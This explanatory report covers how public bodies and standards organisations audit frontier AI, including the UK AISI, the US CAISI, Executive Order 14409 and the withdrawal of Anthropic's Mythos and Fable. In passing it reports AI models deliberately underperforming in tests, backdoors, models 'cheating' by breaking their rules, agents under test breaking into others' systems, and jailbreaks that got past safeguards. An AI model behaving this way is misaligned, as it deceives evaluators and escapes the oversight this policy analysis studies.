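# Governments and standards bodies as auditors of advanced general-purpose AI: their roles and limits

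## What auditing a general-purpose AI system means, and which public bodies do it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by someone other than the developer, to check whether it meets stated claims or criteria. The practice borrows from financial auditing and product safety testing. It is least settled for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, analyse data and operate software on almost any subject. Researchers and officials call the most capable of these at any given time "frontier models". Since 2023 several governments have founded institutes to test frontier models, and regulators, security agencies, standards organisations and international bodies have taken on other parts of the work. People in the field often use "audit", "evaluation" and "inspection" interchangeably, although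 the three require quite different things of a company.

### The basic terms, and one invented release

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. In practice, the word most often means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power was used in training. An audit can include both, but it also needs a qualified examiner, a systematic process and criteria, which may be the company's own statements or a standard it ought to meet. For frontier AI, the paper also requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments did not meet that condition when the paper appeared in January 2026, because they relied on public information and public products. Under this definition,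 much of what is called AI auditing is evaluation.

An invented company, Tarn, illustrates the differences. It plans to release a model, Tarn-3, in four weeks. In its safety policy, Tarn promises that the model will give no meaningful help with attacks on hospital networks, that a safety officer approves every release, and that fewer than fifty employees can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds).

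An evaluator would ask Tarn for access to the model and time to work with it. She might have it attempt a hundred simulated network intrusions, varying the instructions and tools to get its best performance (specialists call this elicitation). She might then report that Tarn-3 completed 31 of them, while its predecessor completed 12. She can leave somebody else to judge whether 31 is too many.

An auditor needs a standard to compare findings against. An auditor holding Tarn to its own policy would want the company's test logs, the signed release decision, the list of accounts that can reach the model's weights, and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. He might rerun some of the intrusions to check Tarn's figures. His report might find that the safety officer signed the release decision, that the promise about hospital networks is doubtful, and that 73 accounts can copy the weights.

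Certification is written assurance (a certificate) from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, according to the *conformity assessment* page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO writes standards but does not certify companies, which go to an outside certification body instead. That body often audits a company before issuing a certificate. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a certification body that audits a company's quality management system and concludes that it meets ISO 9001, a general standard for such systems. Tarn's certifier would ask for written procedures and for records showing that staff follow them, and would report conformity or a list of gaps. A hospital reading the certificate would learn about the 31 intrusions only if the standard covered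 them.

In product testing, inspection can be as simple as weighing shampoo bottles from one batch to check that each holds 700 millilitres, give or take 20. In debates about AI, the word usually implies an official with the power to demand records or enter premises whether or not the company agrees. An inspector at Tarn would ask to see the servers, the model actually running on them and the access logs, and would report to the authority whether the company was in breach on that day.

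An incident investigator examines a system after something has gone wrong. Suppose that six weeks after the release a hospital's network fails and the evidence points to Tarn-3. The investigator would ask for the user's instructions, the model's outputs, the record of every tool it used and the pre-release tests. Her report would reconstruct the sequence of events and assign a cause, perhaps that Tarn had switched off a filter for one business customer a week after the auditor left. Brundage and colleagues include such investigations among event-triggered reviews, which they would also hold after major training runs and releases.

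### The model, the company's processes and the company's claims

The Tarn examiners differ in both their methods and what they examine. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, complained that nobody had settled what an AI audit should examine. It could examine the data and the problem a system is meant to solve, the procedures for building and testing the system, or the developer's management, judged against a standard such as ISO 42001. For frontier AI, the choices are the model, the company's processes and the company's claims.

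Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of how dangerous it is, but the result applies only to the version tested. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an examiner is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer keeps many models, including saved snapshots from training, previews for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate, favourable report on the flagship can mislead readers who assume it also describes the others.

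An examination of processes is broader, covering who decides on a release, how the company protects its model's weights, and what staff do when a test goes badly. Protecting the weights matters because whoever steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, however well those performed in testing. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. Process audits are limited because a company can follow sound procedures and still build a dangerous model, particularly while nobody knows which procedures work.

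A company's claims are the easiest thing to audit because they set the standard the company is judged against. But this rewards companies for promising little. Brundage and colleagues concede that a company that promises only to have "thought about safety" will pass, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well. Auditors then have to decide where to set the pass mark. Faveri and colleagues asked whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81% of some expectation about harm, and found no agreed answer. Tarn's evaluator can count 31 successful intrusions with some confidence, but there is no comparable method for deciding how many should lead Tarn to cancel the release.

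### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The conclusions an examiner can draw depend heavily on the access the company gives her. Black-box access lets her send the model questions and read its answers, much as a paying customer does. With white-box access, she can inspect the weights and the computations inside the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. She may see the model's intermediate reasoning or the raw scores it assigns to possible next words, or she may work with a version that has fewer safeguards.

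The kind of access matters when Tarn-3 refuses a task. If it declines forty of the hundred intrusions, an evaluator with black-box access cannot tell whether it is unable to carry them out or has learned to refuse, and a clever user may later get past the refusal. Testing a version without the refusals settles much of that doubt. White-box access helps find faults that ordinary questions would not reveal, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, though comprehensive audits are costly for models with hundreds of billions or trillions of internal values.

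More access is not always justified. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) matches three levels of access to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with European law. It proposes black-box access with minimal information for minor updates and models of low systemic risk, and grey-box access with substantial information for releases that bring a significant jump in capability. The top level combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

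Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an audit can support to the access auditors have. The lowest level on their four-level scale is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks, and the highest is continuous verification that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

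A claim of "grey-box testing" means little without a list of what the tester received, because sources use the term inconsistently. In their glossary, Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces and raw scores as grey-box access, but their lowest step, which they describe as black-box, includes both, along with the ability to switch off some safety filters. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean knowledge of the organisation that uses the system, its users and its industry, while the model itself stays closed.

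### Why a car or a drug is easier to examine

Crash-test laboratories test cars for a known use, and drug regulators approve a compound for a stated illness at a stated dose. The uses of a general-purpose AI model are less well defined, but the difference is one of degree. Doctors prescribe drugs outside their approved uses, side effects emerge after approval, and recent cars receive software updates. General-purpose models raise all of these problems at once and in a stronger form.

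General-purpose AI systems have no fixed use. Tarn-3 might draft a will in the morning and repair a hospital's database in the afternoon, so any set of tests is a small sample of what people will ask of it. A failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks a capability, because users who try other instructions or connect it to better tools may find capabilities after release that the evaluator missed. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to perform below their ability on purpose, a problem that people testing drugs don't face.

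The product also changes after the audit. A developer can alter its behaviour without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter, adding a tool or routing some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that it can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Switching off Tarn's filter would have caused such a lapse, provided that somebody was watching for the change.

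The problem is worse with agents, which are models set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still contribute to harm when software divides the work into a long chain of steps, each harmless on its own. Testing each component separately will not catch this, and testing whole chains takes far longer.

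An AI developer's staff can use a model in their work before its public release, sometimes with broader permissions than any customer will get, whereas the first people to depend on a new car are normally its buyers. Testing before release, usually called pre-deployment testing, may therefore begin after the model is already in consequential use inside the company. Recall can also be impossible for an open-weight model, because once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and no authority can retrieve the copies.

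### What "AGI-like" adds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. "AGI-like" is a looser term for a system that does a wide range of intellectual work at or near expert level, often acting on its own for hours. Auditing such a system poses the same kinds of difficulty described above, but some of the usual ways around them no longer work. An examiner cannot narrow the tests to a few likely uses when the system is competent in most fields, and cannot easily check hours of expert work without expert help.

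No law uses "superintelligence" as a legal threshold. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same meaning as the existing statutory one and that the order changes no statute. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human purposes, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so it would seem to include a program that recommends films. The order also called for a draft of a new federal definition by late November 2026, but it didn't require anyone to publish the draft, and only Congress could give the new definition legal force.

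When officials and legislators need a threshold, they base it on something easier to measure. A House bill described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* would define an advanced system as one whose training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The bill would also ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It had not become law by early November 2026. Executive Order 14409, President Trump's order on advanced AI and security, uses a cyber benchmark instead. The benchmark is secret, and the National Security Agency (NSA) applies it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Brundage and colleagues prefer a moving threshold, and count as frontier AI any general-purpose system no more than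 a year behind the best. These definitions can classify the same model differently. For example, a model trained with modest computing power might be excellent at hacking, and one with broad expertise might fall short of the cyber benchmark.

### The public bodies, and what divides their supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as Carvao (2025) observed, moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super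 Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks, according to NIST's page of that name, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA and other departments concerned with security have a separate voluntary review.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has legal powers over the models' developers.

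ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international standards for AI, including the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, draft harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

The national institutes also belong to an international network, which began in November 2024 and runs joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence, and a regular intergovernmental dialogue, but neither tests models.

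Six views compete over who should examine frontier models:

- Governments should test the models themselves, as AISI and CAISI do.
- Security agencies should lead a voluntary review, the course that Executive Order 14409 takes.
- A regulator should have legal powers to inspect, with the AI Office as the leading example.
- Private auditors should do the work under a state licence, as independent verification organisations that check developers against outcomes the state has set.
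- Standards bodies should set the test, for any competent examiner to apply.
- An international inspector should examine developers in every country, because the risks cross borders.

Supporters of audits by governments and standards bodies disagree about what an auditor can see, whether it can keep up with the models, and whether its findings are independent and have consequences.

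## The case for governments testing the models themselves

People who want governments to test frontier models themselves worry most about threats to national security, such as a model helping someone grow a dangerous pathogen or shut down a power grid. Governments keep much of what they know about such threats classified. A government scientist with a security clearance can build a test around that knowledge, while a private tester has to work from published material or apply for a clearance.

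The results are sensitive too. If Tarn's evaluator got Tarn-3 to give serious help with a pathogen, her notes would be useful to anyone who wanted the same help. Supporters of government testing would rather keep those notes on a government system than at a commercial firm that works for several developers. They also argue that the state earns nothing from the sale of a model. An auditor picked and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, because the developer decides whether to hire it again the next year.

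Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, added a democratic argument in an October 2026 speech covered by ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He said that other countries are developing much of the technology that will shape British public services and security, and that if the British state cannot meaningfully control this technology, neither can the people it represents. Testing is a modest form of control, but a government that has never examined a system is badly placed to control it in other ways.

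### Which tests need a public examiner

These arguments fit some tests much better than others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audits in nine high-risk fields to try to work out which. Eight are American: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

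For each field, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

To explain the differences, Stein and colleagues scored each field low, medium or high on seven measures. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm could reach outsiders, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills an auditor needs, and public attention. They had to use rough substitutes for several measures, such as an auditor's salary for rarity of skill and the number of news search results for public attention. Public bodies tended to do more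 of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market.

They drew a three-step logic for policymakers from this pattern. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs an independent examiner, and a developer should choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure. The second step is to ask who already has the staff, skill and access to do the work, or could build them most easily. A large volume of audits favours private firms, as long as they do not need to see sensitive information. The third step is to use these answers to choose between a public body, specialists it appoints, a firm the developer selects, and the developer's own staff.

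Suppose Tarn's government wants a white-box test of whether Tarn-3 could help someone make a biological weapon. The possible harm to outsiders is severe, and nobody can estimate the risk well. The test is costly because it needs experts in both AI and biology, and their findings could help an attacker. Few companies can afford to train such models, so a public body could plausibly examine each one, and efficiency is little reason to choose a different tester. These considerations favour testing by the public body or by specialists it appoints, with security clearances. Stein and colleagues suggest that the team might also include senior people from the developer. They would bring knowledge of the product that outsiders lack, but they would also have a stake in the result, which makes it more important that somebody else judges the evidence.

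An audit of Tarn's security, by contrast, can draw on a profession that already exists in other industries. It checks who can copy the model's weights and whether the company's controls work as described. For these audits, Stein and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, with the government accrediting them and penalising poor work. They make an exception for security audits that would expose information harmful to the public. A report explaining how a thief could reach Tarn's weights would surely contain such information, so even a fairly routine audit might have a part that only cleared staff should handle.

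The case for a public examiner is weakest for an ordinary black-box test with a standard set of questions. Such a test is cheap and largely automatic, and the tester needs few of Tarn's secrets. Private auditors could run it, and competition between them might produce better tests. But who should run a test depends on more than the access it requires. Weapons specialists who spent a month trying to get Tarn-3 to produce dangerous instructions would still be running a black-box test, and their results could be as sensitive as those of the white-box test.

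Stein and colleagues describe who audits these industries, but they say they did not measure how well the audits work or show what causes the pattern. They assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that oversight works best when the auditor's strengths match the industry's conditions. Their observations could all be accurate even if the public body in one of these industries does a poor job.

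Their average scores for advanced AI also vary widely, from 1.7 to 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3. By comparison, company accounting scores 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. The lowest score would place AI between financial securities and the cybersecurity of power grids, and the highest would place it above every industry they studied. The logic strongly supports government testing only if one already believes that the risks are severe and poorly understood.

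Governments also have reason to do some testing themselves, even if they later hand the work over, because they can learn from it. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medical products and several areas of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information. They could then write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of their work. Companies with inside access do not always share what they learn. The paper's examples are oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal.

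### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues expect that, if AI stays as risky and concentrated as they fear, public bodies in jurisdictions like the US or the EU will need hundreds of auditing staff. They counted the full-time-equivalent auditing staff at the American public bodies in their case studies and scaled each count to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

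| Field | Auditing staff at the public body | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices and accounting | under 30 each | under 30 each |

The figure of "hundreds" comes from treating AI as similar to the first three rows. Stein and colleagues also assume that some tests would need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Even without the comparison, therefore, a public body testing several companies' models for several threats would need a large staff.

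The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge. The nuclear estimate multiplies a staff of 40 by more than 30, so a miscount of ten people would change the result by over 300. The size of an industry is also a poor guide to how much auditing it needs. If AI companies doubled their revenue by selling the same few models to more customers, the estimated number of auditors would double, although there would be no more models to test. The estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude, which suggests that a small expert team cannot do this work for a whole industry.

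A public body that tests models itself also needs a higher share of technical specialists than one that only supervises private auditors. In aviation and medical devices, where public bodies examine the products themselves, specialists make up 70–90% of the auditing staff. A government that tests models directly must therefore compete with AI developers to hire them.

### How the UK institute works

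Britain has gone further than most countries in testing models itself. Rishi Sunak's government announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, building it from a frontier AI taskforce formed earlier that year. In February 2025, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change brought AISI's remit closer to the national-security argument for having it.

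AISI's website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and developers give it access by agreement. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, but these set out intentions to cooperate and do not oblige either company to submit a model for testing. The October 2026 Budget included an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

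In an early example of this arrangement, in autumn 2024, Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before release. The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. They compared the results with those of the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, because a score on a new test means little without scores from existing models. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch.

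Anthropic released the model on 22 October. Its announcement mentioned the joint testing in one sentence and gave no results. The institutes published their own account, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November. It reported that the American testers had got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. For four weeks, customers knew that two governments had tested the model but did not know the results. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and how the company tested it. The company writes the card, so it decides how much of an outside tester's work to include.

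Even so, the Sonnet test supports part of the case for government testers. They had access to the model before release, which ordinary customers could not have arranged. But a private firm could have done the same work if Anthropic had given it equal access and trusted it with the results. AISI is easier to trust because it is a public body with no product to sell, and it can draw on classified knowledge when a test needs it.

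AISI has also published research on what it calls "cheating", when a model pursues something outside its task or breaks its rules. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve, particularly in critical fields such as cybersecurity.

### What AISI can do without legal powers

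AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part. In *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's expertise but concluded that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. It also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

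AISI's expertise and large budget were not enough to keep its access to frontier models open, because that access depends on the American government as well as on American companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining frontier models. Narayan was able to announce only in October 2026 that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The official statement, reproduced in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), credited work with the developers and the US government.

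Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can reply that goodwill sometimes gets testers more than a law would. A company that trusts AISI may switch off its filters, explain a strange result or share a model early, while an official with a legal order might get only the minimum. They can also argue that Britain has little bargaining power, since companies might launch there later or not at all if it demanded too much. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, notes that the country has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and relies on those from the US and China. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

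The figures support that warning less than they appear to. Smith blames regulatory friction for the delays, but Britain had a rate of 7% without any law giving AISI access to models, so something else must explain at least some of the delays. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU may be a better estimate of the effect of stricter rules, though the two also differ in other ways.

Another objection is that people may mistake AISI's testing for approval. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one. But few customers will have read that paper, and "tested by the UK government" sounds like a pass, particularly when a company announces it without the results. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's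 expertise to "support" companies with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), which made AISI sound partly like a service to the companies it examines.

AISI can reduce this risk by publishing its own findings promptly and stating what it did not test. The Commons committee suggests going further and separating testing from approval. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would then not need to approve anything, so nobody could reasonably mistake its participation for approval.

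Even without such a regulator, AISI can influence people who do have power. In late November 2026, its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks and published their advice in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee the same day and called for an international agreement. A private auditor probably wouldn't have received that kind of attention. However, the companies were only asked to be transparent and work with AISI.

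### Whether Britain has given AISI a legal basis

By the end of November 2026, it had not. The government spent much of the year moving towards some legal powers over AI, though not obviously towards powers for AISI. In a February debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, it described the bill as technology-neutral and cited AISI as part of its existing response to AI risk, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records.

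The position changed after a summer in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. On 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained to ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

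Commentators disagree about the scope of the new clause. Smith thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models and punish those that refuse. On her reading, a developer could be covered by the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

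The difference matters a great deal for testing before release. Under Smith's reading, ministers could perhaps use the clause to get AISI's scientists into a company that had refused them. A power that applies only after an incident would help an investigator once a hospital's network had failed, but would not give anyone the right to examine Tarn-3 in the four weeks before its launch. Both writers describe powers for the government, which alone would not put AISI on a statutory footing. Secondary legislation may settle much of how those powers work. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office still said that the government "will pass" the bill.

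## The case for voluntary review led by security agencies

The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, chose a voluntary review while Britain was moving towards legal powers over developers. President Trump gave the review's central decision to the NSA, the intelligence agency that breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications. Supporters think a licensing system would do harm, so they don't see the lack of compulsion as a weakness.

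Supporters of voluntary review worry most about China. A company that needs a licence has to wait for an official to approve each release, and Chinese developers can use the delay to catch up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, also fears that the biggest companies would capture a licensing system. Large developers can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that licensing requires, so they may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out.

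These supporters consider cyberattack the most urgent danger. In April 2026, Anthropic described its new Mythos model as far ahead of others in cybersecurity and restricted it to selected organisations. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) describes the alarm that followed among governments, banks and utilities. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Officials therefore want to see such a model early enough to repair the systems it could break into, and they want people who understand attackers to examine it.

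Security agencies have reasons to keep their tests secret. A published test could show foreign hackers which abilities worry American officials, and developers could train their models to score well on it.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from an episode involving encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks stayed secret for months before the NSA issued a public warning and specific guidance for companies in early December. Companies may share such news more readily with an agency that can keep a secret and cannot fine them. VandeHei also considers the NSA the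 only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section, on new models, gave several agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

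| Agency | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps develop the tests and the framework; its director makes the determination about covered models |
| Treasury | Helps develop the tests and the framework; sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps develop the tests and the framework; advises the NSA director; directs the defence of civilian government systems |
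| NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework, through the Commerce Secretary |

The order does not list NIST among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about covered models, nor does it mention CAISI, NIST's testing centre. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST notable. It also pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on those criteria.

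Suppose Tarn thinks that Tarn-3 might be good enough at hacking to count as a covered model. It can ask the government to decide while the model is still in development. If the government decides that the model is covered, Tarn can give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two can choose together. They might pick a bank or a power company that needs to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. The release to partners may come well before the public release. Tarn could also offer the government much less than 30 days.

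The order sets no pass mark. A model that crosses the threshold qualifies for early government access, but the order does not require its developer to add safeguards or delay the release. The review is therefore an evaluation rather than an audit. It also covers only cyber abilities, so Tarn-3 would not count as a covered model if it were poor at hacking but could help someone grow a pathogen.

The last part of the section bars officials from using it to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it covers only what officials do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves any power that the law already gives a department. Officials can still use other laws, as the Commerce Secretary did ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If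 officials used another law to block a release, Tarn could challenge their use of that law but could not sue them for breaching the order.

### The unpublished framework

White House staff presented the finished framework to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that they did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details. A White House official did say that the tests check, among other things, whether a model can find vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*.

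The argument for secret tests does not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the agencies to hide the rules for taking part. Officials could publish how long a review lasts, who sees the model, how they protect a company's secrets and what happens after a worrying result, without revealing any test questions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework private.

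The framework also leaves out open-weight models. Officials told the companies that they would review only "closed" models such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. One practical reason is that the NSA can download an open-weight model after release and test it without the developer's help. Another is that it can hardly expect a Chinese company to submit one before release. But early testing is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are public. The exclusion also fits badly with the argument about China, since an American company with a closed model may wait for a review while a Chinese company with an open one does not. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters in June that it was still unclear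 how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

By late August, it was unclear whether the reviews had begun. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not confirm that any developer had given it an unreleased one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He was also talking about acquiring AI for the NSA's own work, so the agency is a potential customer for the models it examines. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks might be both a danger and something the agency would like to use. This gives the NSA an interest in the models that a civilian tester would not have, though it does not make the agency's tests inaccurate.

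### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI was already testing models under separate agreements. On 5 May 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the companies. They also allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. This form of grey-box access lets CAISI measure abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide.

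CAISI looks at national-security risks in general, a wider remit than that of the NSA's benchmark. But NIST describes the results as a source of "voluntary product improvements" and government knowledge, and does not mention any power to stop a release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This total shows that CAISI was active, but not how thoroughly it examined any one model. NIST did not name the models or say how long the tests lasted or what share took place before release. Several evaluations could concern the same model, and some may not have depended on an agreement, since CAISI had also published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

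In the same announcement, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, Trump's order gave the NSA the decision on covered models. A developer could now face both a civilian centre that tests for several kinds of risk and an intelligence agency that decides whether its model is a cyber danger, and be unsure which opinion would count.

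### How the government took Mythos and Fable offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to approved partners for defensive security work. According to a company source in Axios' *AI+* (2026), Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the release and had received explicit approval to deploy Fable.

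Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users could get past the safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model to do something its safeguards should block. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and told it to withdraw both models because of a national security threat. The source said they did not explain the threat. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls, which barred it from giving any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

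An administration official gave Axios a different account, saying that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official may have been referring to the telephone call on 12 June, in which case both accounts could be true. Otherwise, the accounts conflict on whether the government had approved the model.

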